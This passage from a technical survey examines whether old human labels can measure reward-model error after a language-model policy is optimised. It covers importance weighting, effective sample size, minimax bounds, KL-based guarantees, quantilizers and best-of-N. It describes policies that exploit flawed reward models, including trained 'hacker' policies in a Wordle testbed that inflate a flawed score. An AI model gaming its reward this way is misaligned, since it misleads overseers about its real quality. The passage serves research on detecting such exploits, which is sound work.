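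Conditioned on an exploit, the optimised policy produces exploits with certainty and the reference policy produces them with probability 0.001. The density ratio is 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats, and the required sample is about 1,000 labels instead of 10. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show how this divergence splits in two:

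KL given an exploit = log(1/reference probability of an exploit) + KL between the two policies' exploits.

The second term is zero here because the example treats all exploits as alike. Suppose instead that exploits come in the two phrasings described earlier, and the optimised policy almost always uses one of them. Full-text weights then make the second term about 0.7 nats, which doubles the requirement to about 2,000 labels. If training had led the policy to use a phrasing found in only one in a thousand reference exploits, the requirement would be about a million. Weighting on a good summary of the response removes the second term, but no weighting removes the first.

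Estimation only starts to work at around a thousand labels. Chatterjee and Diaconis left a range of sample sizes around their threshold undecided. Beh and colleagues closed that gap by showing that estimation works exactly when the density ratio at a typical response from the conditioned policy is tiny compared with the number of labels, which must therefore be many times 1,000. They also note the simpler requirement that the event must turn up in the sample. Even a log of 3,000 labels contains no exploits 5% of the time. Getting the standard error down to 20% of the true value takes about 25 exploits, or 25,000 labels, and getting it down to 10% takes about 100,000 labels.

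The overall KL divergence can greatly understate how many old labels are needed. If exploits were one in a million under the reference policy instead of one in a thousand, the divergence would rise only from 2.3 to 5.1 nats, and exp(KL) would be about 160, but the evaluator would need at least a million labels. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that an old log is large enough, unless the evaluator also knows that the reward error isn't concentrated on responses that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

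### A limit on every estimator

These results concern importance weighting, but no estimator can reliably measure the reward error from a log that contains no exploits. Suppose that exploits have a true reward of 0.1 in one possible world, as in the example, which makes the mean reward error 0.34. In another, the same responses have a true reward of 0.95, and the mean reward error is zero. A log without exploits looks the same in both worlds, so any estimator must return the same number for both and be wrong by at least 0.17 in one of them. With 200 labels, 82% of logs contain no exploits.

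Statisticians make such arguments general with minimax bounds. They take the estimator with the smallest possible worst-case error and prove that even this error cannot fall below some level. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proved such a bound for the setting of a prompt, a response and one observed reward. They fix the distribution of prompts and both policies, and take the worst case only over rewards. The mean reward of a response can be anything between 0 and a known maximum R, and the random noise in a label has a standard deviation of at most σ. If prompts are so varied that none appears twice, and R and σ are the same for every response, then every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least

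C(σ² + R²)/(700n).

Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator match this bound up to a constant factor, provided the doubly robust estimator's fitted model predicts only values between 0 and R. To hold the worst-case error steady, an evaluator must therefore increase the number of labels in proportion to the coverage coefficient, whatever the estimator. The constant 700 makes the bound far too low to use as a forecast. The theorem also applies only to large logs, which in the running example, with R = 1 and σ = 0.2, means more than 300,000 labels.

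In their proof, Wang and colleagues flip a biased coin to set the reward for each combination of prompt and response to R or 0. The rewards then stay fixed, but because no prompt repeats, a label on one response gives no information about the reward of any other particular response. This makes estimation difficult because the evaluator cannot distinguish the fixed rewards from random noise, and large density ratios magnify both in the same way.

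Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, cover small logs as well, in the simpler case of one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is, up to a constant factor,

(optimised policy's share of S)² + (1/n) Σ π_ref(y) · w(y)², summed over responses outside S.

Here S is a set of responses with large density ratios, chosen to make the total as small as possible. Ma and colleagues call the old data "essentially useless" for responses in S. In the worst case, an estimator that assumes a reward of zero for these responses does as well as any other.

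If the example's three kinds of response are the only ones, putting exploits in S adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared error, and leaving them out adds 160/n. Exploits therefore belong in S when n is below 1,000, the same threshold as in the rare-event theorem. Below that threshold, the worst-case squared error stays around 0.16 (again up to a constant), and collecting a few hundred more old labels hardly reduces it.

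All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the reference policy's probabilities. Ma and colleagues show that without them, the worst-case squared error can grow by a further factor nearly proportional to the number of responses the new policy might give. That number is enormous for a language model, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on preference data pooled from unknown sources. Poor coverage also limits training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound, also tied to coverage, for every method that learns only from preference pairs drawn from a fixed policy.

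### What an assumption about the reward can buy

The worst case includes rewards that follow no pattern, and real reward errors may well be more regular. The standard assumption is that a fitted model of the reward is consistent, meaning that its predictions approach the truth as labels accumulate. The R² term then disappears from the limiting error, leaving label noise, still multiplied by squared weights, and ordinary variation between prompts. Wang and colleagues doubt that consistency is often achievable, because simple models tend to be biased and flexible ones need too much data when the inputs have many dimensions.

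A more specific assumption is that the reward is a linear function of some known features. According to *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila and Krishnamurthy, 2026), guarantees in this setting typically depend on how well the logged data span the features that the new policy visits, not on how often the log contains the same responses. For example, if the reward model overrated every response in exact proportion to its exaggeration, its error on extremely exaggerated responses could be calculated from its error on mildly exaggerated ones in the log. But the log cannot show whether the proportion holds at levels of exaggeration it doesn't contain.

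Wang and colleagues propose a compromise called Switch, which uses weighting where the density ratio is below a threshold and a fitted model where it is above. On ten classification datasets, a version that combined Switch with the doubly robust estimator did better than all the standard methods. Ma and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, Switch's worst-case error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for logs of every size. In their simulation, though, the poorly covered actions made up a small share of the new policy's choices, and the share shrank as the problem grew, so mistakes about them had little effect. In the running example, a threshold of 100 would mean using the fitted model for the exploits, and the estimate would be 0.24, as under the direct method. The estimate would depend entirely on the model, because the exploits are 40% of the optimised policy's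 output and the source of all its reward error.

### Effective sample size and its blind spot

Few evaluators work out a required sample size in advance. Most weight the log they have and then check its effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that this is roughly n/C, but with C estimated only from the weights in the log, which explains the misleading figures in the running example. If the log of 1,000 responses contains one exploit, the estimate of C is 161, which is about right, and the effective sample size is about 6. If it contains no exploit, the estimate drops to 2.7 and the effective sample size rises to about 370.

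*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) proves that the effective sample size can completely fail to show that samples miss part of the target. If the sampling distribution matches the target exactly within some region and never leaves it, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum, however much of the target lies outside. In a test with eight well-separated clusters, a sampler that covered only one had an effective sample size of about 99% of the maximum while missing 87% of the target. Neural networks trained to sample from the target reached two of the eight clusters. Their effective sample sizes were 91% to 97% of the maximum, and they missed 78% to 87% of the target. Landesberg and Narayan report a similar failure on chatbot data, where weighted estimators did badly despite effective sample sizes above 90%.

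Other summaries of the weights have the same weakness. Sanz-Alonso suggests a version of effective sample size based on the KL divergence, which is even more reassuring for the log without exploits, at about 670. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate if this average is below, say, 0.01. In the single log without exploits, the share is 0.007. In their own counterexample, which closely resembles the running example, the sampling distribution is uniform over a large number of points and the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. There is also no safe universal cut-off. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that effective sample size could rank different logging systems by their overlap with a new policy, but that a cut-off suited to one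 setting did not carry over to another.

A better check for missing responses is the plain average of the raw weights, which should be close to 1. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) uses it to test whether an advertising log recorded its probabilities correctly. Xu proves that when the sampling distribution never reaches part of the target, the expected average equals the share of the target it reaches. In the running example, the reference policy can produce exploits, so the expected average is 1, but a log that happens to contain none still gives 0.6. The spread of the weights in that log gives the average a standard error of about 0.025, so 0.6 is 16 standard errors below 1. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the log were representative.

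Self-normalising removes the warning because it divides each weight by the average weight, which makes the new average 1 whatever the log contains. In the log without exploits, it multiplies every weight by 1.67, as if the optimised policy gave two-thirds ordinary responses and one-third strong ones. The effective sample size cannot be used to detect the problem either, because multiplying every weight by a constant leaves it unchanged. An evaluator should therefore record the average before normalising, which is possible with language models because both probabilities are known exactly and not just up to a constant.

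The check's average can come out right even when the reference probabilities are wrong if the evaluator had to estimate them from the log's own frequencies, as *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) points out. The check can also miss small omissions from the log. If exploits made up 1% of the optimised policy's output and the log had none, the average would be about 0.99, well within ordinary noise. The missing responses would change the mean reward error by less than 0.01, but the mean would be the wrong quantity to check if each one did serious harm.

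## Has reweighting old labels worked on language models?

In the few tests on language models, reweighting was accurate for policies close to the one that generated the log and mostly failed for the rest. The largest test is the benchmark in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which ranks five chatbot policies by the average quality of their answers. An evaluator needs the same average to calculate the mean reward error, and the other quantity needed, the reward model's mean score, takes little compute.

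### Ranking five chatbots from one log

Landesberg and Narayan used 4,961 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous chatbots. The logging policy, which corresponds to the reference policy, was the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were a clone (the same model and instructions with a new random seed), the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give poor and confusing answers.

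GPT-5 graded every response, and its grades were treated as the true reward. GPT-4.1 nano, which was about 16 times cheaper, supplied the scores. The benchmark tested 13 estimators on samples of 500 to about 5,000 prompts. The estimators had GPT-5 grades for 5% to 100% of the prompts in a sample, and each setting was repeated with 50 random seeds.

All but one of the estimators first calibrated the scores by fitting a curve from score to expected grade on graded responses from the logging policy. The weighted estimators then averaged the calibrated scores over old responses, using density ratios as weights. The direct estimators averaged scores over fresh responses from the policy being evaluated.

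| Estimator | Responses used | Pairs of policies ordered correctly | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | Old | 38% | 0.160 |
| Weighting with stabilised weights | Old | 47% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Both | 78% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | Both | 91% | 0.022 |
| Uncalibrated scores | Fresh | 91% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated scores | Fresh | 92% | 0.022 |
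| Calibrated scores, adjusted for length | Fresh | 94% | 0.026 |

Guessing would order half the pairs correctly, so neither weighted estimator was useful for ranking. Noise alone would not usually push accuracy down to 38%, but all 50 seeds used the same log, so the same few heavily weighted responses may have caused the same mistakes across seeds.

Even uncalibrated scores ordered 91% of pairs correctly on fresh responses, so most of the advantage came from the fresh responses rather than calibration. Adding old responses to the fresh ones didn't help, since the doubly robust estimator also reached 94% with the same adjustment for length. These results are encouraging for fresh responses, but none of the five policies had been trained against the cheap judge. Compared with GPT-5's grades, the calibrated scores already overrated the deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31, and a policy trained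 to score highly could well be harder to judge.

The clone provides a simple test of the weights because its true density ratio is 1 for every response. Its effective sample size should therefore be 100% of the log, but it was 26%. The evaluators had recomputed each response's probability through a hosted service, and small numerical differences add up over a long response. If the errors in the log ratio follow a normal distribution, 26% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats, which makes a typical weight wrong by a factor of three. An outside auditor may not be able to compute the weights at all. Landesberg and Narayan found only one hosting company that reliably supported the calculation, and the major closed providers did not offer it for their chat models.

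For the three policies that really differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size was 0.4% to 0.7% of the 4,961 responses, or about 20 to 35 responses. Numerical error cannot easily explain all of that drop, since it affects the clone too.

### A floor on the standard error

Landesberg and Narayan explain this partly with a lower bound on the standard error of a weighted estimate. For any set T of responses, let α be the new policy's probability of producing a response in T, β the reference policy's probability, and σ the smallest standard deviation of the label noise for any response in T.

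A weighted label w·Y varies partly because the responses differ and partly because the labels are noisy. The noise in T alone contributes at least

σ² · (reference policy's average of w², counting only responses in T).

The weights have to raise the share of T from β to α, so the average weight inside T is α/β. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, which makes the expression at least σ² · β · (α/β)², or σ²α²/β. If the weights vary inside T, the exact value is larger by a factor of 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' responses within T. Dividing by the number of labels n and taking the square root gives

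standard error ≥ [σα/√(βn)] · √(1 + χ²).

In the running example, T is the set of exploits, α = 0.4, β = 0.001 and χ² = 0. With 1,000 labels and a noise level of 0.2, the bound is 0.08. Plain weighting had a standard deviation of 0.34 even without label noise, because the number of exploits in the log varies so much. The bound leaves out this variation, so it can be far too low.

For the benchmark, T contains the responses to which the new policy assigns about as high a probability per token as it does to its own, with the cut-off set so that 90% of the new policy's responses are in T. The share of the logging policy's responses in T was 80% when the new policy was the clone, 49% when it was the policy with different instructions, 26% when it was the unhelpful one and 19% when it was the larger model. Landesberg and Narayan recommend against weighted estimates when this share is below 70%,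 and only the clone is above that threshold.

Their figures fit poorly with their conclusion that the logging policy rarely visits the regions that matter. Between 19% and 49% of logged responses fell in T, which makes α/√β only 1.3 to 2.1, while the full factor by which they say standard errors grow is 24 to 61. Nearly all of the increase must therefore come from differences inside T. The policy with different instructions had the largest factor, although half of the logged responses fell in its region. A response can be as predictable as a policy's usual output without resembling it, so this share is a weak check on overlap.

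The bound also cannot show how much of the failure came from poor overlap and how much from miscalculated probabilities, which Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge they could not separate.

### What nearly equal weights return

The proof of the bound uses the correct weights. Stabilised weights can give the estimate a much smaller standard error, but only by biasing it. Landesberg and Narayan built their stabilised weights by fitting one set that could only rise with the judge's score and another that could only fall. They then blended the two sets to minimise the variance of the estimate, with the option of including a constant weight of 1, and capped the variance of the blend. The blending step doesn't penalise bias, so it tends to favour weights that hardly vary.

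After this treatment the effective sample size rose from 0.6% to 95% for the policy with different instructions, to 82% for the larger model and to 85% for the unhelpful policy. Dutta, Liu and Tang argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that such figures indicate a reliable estimate less generally than evaluators often assume, and the benchmark illustrates this well.

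When the weights average 1, the effective sample size as a fraction of the log is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the weights. If that fraction is 95%, v is about 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so most responses have weights between 0.8 and 1.2. The weighted average reward will usually be close to the old policy's plain average. The difference is the covariance between weight and reward, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations.

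Under this limit, the weighted estimate for the unhelpful policy cannot be correct. An effective sample size of 85% means the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.43. Suppose the logging policy's average reward is 0.75, roughly the level that Landesberg and Narayan give for the ordinary policies. A reward between 0 and 1 with that average has a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The weighted estimate therefore cannot fall below about 0.56, but they put the policy's true quality at about 0.48. Calibrated scores vary much less than this maximum, so the actual estimate was probably closer to 0.75.

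It also explains why stabilised weighting had an error of only 0.025 but ordered policies no better than chance. The error figure leaves out the unhelpful policy, and the remaining ones were similar in quality to the logging policy. An estimator that returns roughly the same number for each of them will have a small error but can't rank them. The benchmark did not include the obvious comparison, which is to use the logging policy's plain average as an estimator.

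This kind of estimate would be badly wrong in the running example. For a log of 1,000 responses with one exploit, no set of weights with an effective sample size of 95% can give a mean reward error above about 0.007, while the true mean error is 0.34.

### Retraining the reward model with weights

Ackermann and colleagues use density ratios to correct the reward model itself. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a policy against it for 100,000 sampled responses. It then weights each of the original labelled pairs by how much likelier the pair has become under the current policy, and trains a new reward model on the weighted pairs. Policy training continues against the new reward model, and the cycle can repeat. The method needs no new labels, and in one test three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training.

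The theoretical case for this rests on an error bound. Let W be the largest possible weight, C the largest possible loss on a pair, and n the number of pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained reward model's average loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W · R + W · C · √[(2/n) · ln(2/δ)],

where R (the Rademacher complexity) measures how easily the reward model could fit random noise in n pairs. Both terms shrink as n grows, so with enough labels the weighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy. Ordinary training has no such guarantee.

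But both terms also grow in proportion to W. With the 278,496 labelled pairs used in the experiments, the second term is about 0.005 · W · C at 95% confidence. Once W passes about 200, the bound exceeds C and is uninformative, because no loss can be larger than C. A pair of exploits in the running example has a weight of 160,000, far above that threshold.

In their toy problem, Ackermann and colleagues used the raw weights, and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum while standard training stalled. For language models they used the flattened weights described earlier, capping the ratio at 10 and raising it to the power 0.001, so no weight could exceed 1.0023. Even without the cap, a pair that had become e⁵⁰ times likelier would get a weight of only 1.05. The theorem applies to raw weights, but the reward model in the language model experiments was trained on a loss very close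 to the ordinary, unweighted one.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that their power of 0.001 is roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the per-token density ratios. For their 106-token responses, a geometric mean would need a power of about 0.009 for a single response, or half that for a pair. Their power is several times smaller, so their weights are flatter than a geometric mean would make them.

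Even so, the full method outperformed standard reinforcement learning in every setting tested. The measure was how often the 8-billion-parameter gold reward model scored a policy's response above a reference response from the dataset.

| Model and task | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
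| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages results over several seeds (three). In another test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with three rounds.

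The weights may have contributed little to these gains, because the method makes two other changes each time it retrains the reward model. It resets part of the training machinery, and it measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further from the original. Ackermann and colleagues tested each change separately on Pythia 1B, keeping the original reward model. Standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, the reset alone 60.0%, and the new KL reference alone 67.5%. The full method won 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three.

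So moving the KL reference, with no reweighting at all, produced 7.9 of the 9 points gained with two rounds. The remaining 1.1 points come from a single seed, and across three seeds the two-round result had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The case for the weights looks somewhat better with three rounds, where the gap is 4.2 points, but if the control moved its reference only once, that comparison also gives the full method an extra move. (Simply weakening the KL penalty improved standard training too, though not to the level of the full method.)

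Changing the power did not produce a clear pattern either. Without the cap, win rates were 74.3% at a power of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for standard training. If the correction caused most of the improvement, win rates would probably vary more regularly with its strength. The published comparisons omit the most informative control, a power of zero, which would retrain the reward model on equally weighted pairs and keep everything else the same. They also report the language models' win rates but not the retrained reward model's accuracy on the new policy's responses. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that the whole procedure trains better policies, but weak evidence that reweighting old labels reduced reward error.

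### Tests with exact weights

Landesberg and Narayan ran a simulation in which the weights were known exactly, so numerical error could not explain a failure. The artificial responses were 25 to 400 tokens long. For medium and large policy changes, the error of weighted estimates grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5 as responses became longer, while the error of direct estimates stayed near 0.01.

The simulated reward depended only on the first token, plus noise, so the later tokens added variance to the weights but no information about quality. Weighting on the first token alone would have avoided this extra variance. This is weighting on a summary of the response, with the advantage that the simulation's designers knew the first token was a sufficient summary.

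A doubly robust estimate can fail less visibly when the two distributions barely overlap. *OTROPE* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation with 1,000 logged responses and a deliberately inaccurate fitted model. Nearly all the density ratios are close to zero, so the correction term almost vanishes and the fitted model's bias remains. An evaluator who saw only the tiny correction might conclude that the fitted model was accurate.

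Reweighting is easier for best-of-N because a response's weight depends only on how its score ranks against other reference responses to the same prompt, so the evaluator does not have to compute the probability of any text. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies these weights to 3,973 grade-school mathematics problems. The effective sample size falls from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256 and about 10 at N = 512. Useful labels are therefore lost even with exact weights, but the loss can be predicted fairly well from the coverage coefficient, which is about 128 at N = 256 and implies an effective sample size of 31.

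*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (August 2026) is the most direct test on policies that exploit a flawed score. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word, and coloured tiles show which letters are right. The player was a language model with half a billion parameters, restricted to 156 words so that its exact probability for every possible guess was available. The log held 2,000 games by a competent policy that guessed at random 15% of the time, so every word had a probability of at least about 0.001, with small changes as words were used up.

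The flawed score gave too much credit for yellow tiles, which mark correct letters in the wrong place. The true reward was higher for solving the word in fewer guesses. Seven attempts to produce an exploiting policy by reinforcement learning failed, so the model was instead trained to imitate a scripted player that sought yellow tiles. A policy counted as a certified hacker if, in fresh games, its score was higher and its true reward lower than those of the starting model. One certified hacker solved 64.5% of words, compared with 58% for the logging policy, but it needed more guesses, and its true reward was 0.207 compared with 0.256.

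The estimates below are self-normalised averages of the flawed score, with weights calculated over whole games. The effective sample size is a fraction of the 2,000 games.

| New policy | Actual score | Estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different training, still competent | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397 | 0.64 |
| Trained on the flawed score, no exploit learned | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.48 |
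| Worse on both score and true reward | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 |
| Much better player | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 |
| Mild hacker | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 |
| Hacker that solves more words | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 |
| Severe hacker | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 |

For the three policies with an effective sample size above 0.05, the threshold set in advance, the estimates were within about 0.015 of the actual score. All three hackers in the test had an effective sample size that rounds to 0.00, which means fewer than ten useful games out of 2,000. Two of their estimates were still close, but the third was off by 0.12, and an evaluator could not have identified it from the log. The two close estimates may have been luck, since so few games dominated the average, or the heavily weighted games may have been typical of the hackers and so had typical scores.

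The random guesses guaranteed support, but overlap could still be poor. A word with probability 0.001 in the log can have a density ratio of about 1,000, and these ratios multiply over up to six guesses.

A collapsed effective sample size is not a reliable alarm for reward hacking. The much better player improved both the score and the true reward but still fell below the threshold, while the policy that was worse on both measures passed. In a further comparison, a harmless policy was adjusted until its weights had about the same variance as those of the hacker that solved more words. None of the six diagnostics tried, which were based on the weights and weighted estimates, met the criterion set in advance for detecting hacking and not just distance from the logging policy.

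The groups did separate on another measure, how often the new policy chose words to which the logging policy gave only the minimum probability. This was at most 5% for the harmless policies, 12% for the one that got worse and 15% to 16% for the hackers. The experiment did not include a hacker that exploits familiar words or a good player that prefers unfamiliar ones, and either could be an exception to this pattern.

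These results come from one small model and one logging policy, with a single seed for the off-policy estimates. The hackers all learned from scripted players that chased the same flawed score, so an exploit that emerged during reinforcement learning might overlap with the log more or less than these exploits did. The estimates in the table are of that flawed score, which a developer who can run the new policy already knows. Estimating the true reward would require the same weights on the logged games, and for the hackers almost none of those games would count.

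## What does keeping the policy close to its starting point guarantee?

Old labels that cannot give a good estimate of the reward error may still support an upper bound on it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the KL penalty as keeping the policy near the responses that the reward model learned from, so that the reward model's errors do limited damage. Any such guarantee requires knowing how far the policy has moved and how large the errors are on reference responses.

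### Three upper bounds

All three bounds start from the fact behind importance weighting, that the mean error under the optimised policy equals the reference policy's average of w · e, where w is the density ratio and e the error on a response. The simplest bound replaces every density ratio with the largest one:

mean |e| under the optimised policy ≤ (largest w) · mean |e| under the reference policy.

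In the running example, this gives 400 × 0.00085 = 0.34. The bound is exact here because the exploits have the largest density ratio and account for all the error.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a policy around this bound called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so if costs are never negative, the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. In the example, a quantilizer that ranks by the reward model with q = 0.01 would give exploits 10% of the time and strong responses 90%. Its mean reward error would be 0.085, which equals the bound, and its mean true reward would be 0.73, compared with 0.515 for the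 reference policy and 0.40 for the optimised one.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in one sense. As a comment on *explained simply quantilizers* puts it, if all you know about the costs is that a base policy keeps their average low, no other policy earns more reward for the same worst-case expected cost. The guarantee therefore depends on how far the base policy can be trusted. *When to use quantilization* argues that people who write a reward function may overlook some failures but should notice the ones they often commit themselves. That seems reasonable when the base policy imitates people, but less so when it is a language model with faults of its own. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

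The second bound uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The reference policy's average of w² is the coverage coefficient C, so

mean e under the optimised policy ≤ √(C · mean squared error under the reference policy).

With C = 161 and a mean squared error of 0.00072, the bound is 0.341.

The third bound uses the KL divergence. Take any positive number λ and imagine a policy q that multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(λe) and rescales. The KL divergence from the optimised policy π to q cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

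KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (mean e under π) + log(reference average of e^(λe)) ≥ 0.

Rearranging,

mean e under π ≤ [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log(reference average of e^(λe))] / λ.

The average of e^(λe) is called the exponential moment of the error. The evaluator can choose whichever λ makes the bound smallest. In the example, the best λ is about 7.8, which gives a bound of 0.37. The bound is higher than the true value of 0.34 because it covers every policy within 2.33 nats of the reference policy, including one that gives exploits 43.6% of the time and leaves the other responses in their original proportions.

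A less strict measure of distance therefore requires a stricter measure of error. The largest density ratio requires only the mean absolute error, the coverage coefficient requires the mean squared error, and the KL divergence requires an exponential moment, which a single large error can greatly increase.

### The input that a test set may miss

A developer can estimate the distances without labels, by generating responses from the optimised policy and computing their density ratios. Measuring the error on reference responses is harder, because a log of 1,000 labels may well contain no exploits. The table shows the bounds in that case. The true mean error is 0.34 in every column.

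| Bound | Reference errors known exactly | Log without exploits, at face value | Same log, 95% confidence | Harmless errors of ±0.1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 0.34 | 0 | 1.2 | 40 |
| Coverage coefficient | 0.341 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| KL divergence | 0.37 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Taken at face value, a log with no errors makes every bound zero, but a careful evaluator would allow for the possibility that the log missed some errors by chance. If labels are exact and no error exceeds 1, an evaluator who sees 1,000 correct scores in a row can be 95% confident that the reward model is wrong on fewer than 0.3% of reference responses. The resulting bounds are valid but weak. For comparison, even without labels, the mean error in the example cannot exceed the mean score of 0.74, because true rewards are never below zero.

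In the last column, the reward model also overrates half of all other responses by 0.1 and underrates the other half by 0.1, so these errors cancel out under both policies. The first two bounds become useless because they ignore the sign of an error and allow for all the common small errors falling where the density ratio is highest. The KL bound hardly changes. Real reward models make small errors on nearly everything, so the close agreement in the first column makes the first two bounds look more useful than they would be in practice.

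Even the KL bound is useful only if exploits are very rare under the reference policy. For a developer to guarantee that exploits make up less than 10% of the policy's output, they would have to be rarer than about one in 300 billion under the reference policy at a KL divergence of 2.33 nats. At 10 nats, they would have to be rarer than about one in 10⁴⁵, and no test set could establish either rate.

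### Best-of-N

The guarantees are much better for best-of-N when N is small. Suppose each reference response has a rank u between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the density of the selected response's rank as N · u^(N−1), which never exceeds N. In the example, the first bound therefore limits the mean reward error to N × 0.00085.

| N | Exploit wins | Mean score | Mean true reward | Mean reward error | Upper bound |
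|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.00085 | 0.00085 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.673 | 0.659 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 61 | 5.9% | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 400 | 33% | 0.849 | 0.569 | 0.280 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.895 | 0.357 | 0.537 | 0.85 |

The true reward peaks near N = 61 and drops below the reference policy's at about N = 520, while the score keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern and three others, in which the true reward only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises.

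Best-of-N can return a wrongly scored response only if at least one of the N draws is wrongly scored. If the reward model is wrong on a share δ of reference responses, the probability of at least one such draw is 1 − (1 − δ)^N. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that any change to the true rewards of the top-scoring share δ of responses changes best-of-N's average true reward by at most this probability times the range of possible rewards. The log without exploits puts a 95% limit of 0.3% on δ, so the mean reward error of best-of-16 is at most 0.047. An ordinary held-out test can therefore support a useful guarantee about an optimised policy even when the test sample contains no exploits. At N = 400, the bound is much weaker, at 0.70.

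An evaluator can also estimate best-of-N's true reward directly from a pool of K labelled reference responses to the same prompt. Rank them by score, from lowest to highest. If someone draws N of them without replacement, the response in position j wins when the other N − 1 draws all come from the j − 1 responses below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the probability of this is

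C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N).

Multiplying each response's true reward by this probability and summing the results gives an unbiased estimate for every N up to K from the same pool of labels. (Tied responses share the average of their rewards.) The estimate still depends on how many exploits happen to be in the pool. For K = 1,000 and N = 400, the estimated reward error is 0 with no exploits in the pool, 0.34 with one and 0.54 with two. Gui and colleagues also prove that a pool of K responses cannot show that the true reward will keep rising beyond N = K, because the reward model could still have a fault confined to a smaller fraction of top-scoring responses.

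The pool calculation was applied to 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using public pools of 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. One reward model's results peaked at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by N = 32. Three others reduced correctness from the first extra draw, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. Capping N using half the labels improved correctness on the other half by about 9 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points overall. However, an exploit that occurs in one in a thousand responses would be selected only 3% of the time at N = 32, so these pools mostly test for common faults.

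Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, went much further, up to N = 8,192. Their theory concerns regret, which is the true reward of some good comparison policy minus that of the policy in use. For rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N's regret is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

C*/N + √(N · mean squared error under the reference policy),

where C* is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. The first term covers the risk that none of the N draws is good enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the Cauchy-Schwarz bound with N in place of the coverage coefficient, and it grows. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret really does grow in proportion to the second term, up to logarithms, so no cleverer analysis could remove it.

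Their experiments used about 20,000 responses per problem from small language models. On grade-school mathematics, using a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters to select among N = 8,192 responses reduced accuracy by 3% to 12% relative to a single response, depending on the language model. With the largest of their four reward models, the same N raised accuracy by 6% to 64%. Whether a large N helps or hurts therefore depends on the reward model, and an evaluator cannot use the bound to tell which will happen without knowing the reward model's error on reference responses.

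### Errors with heavy tails

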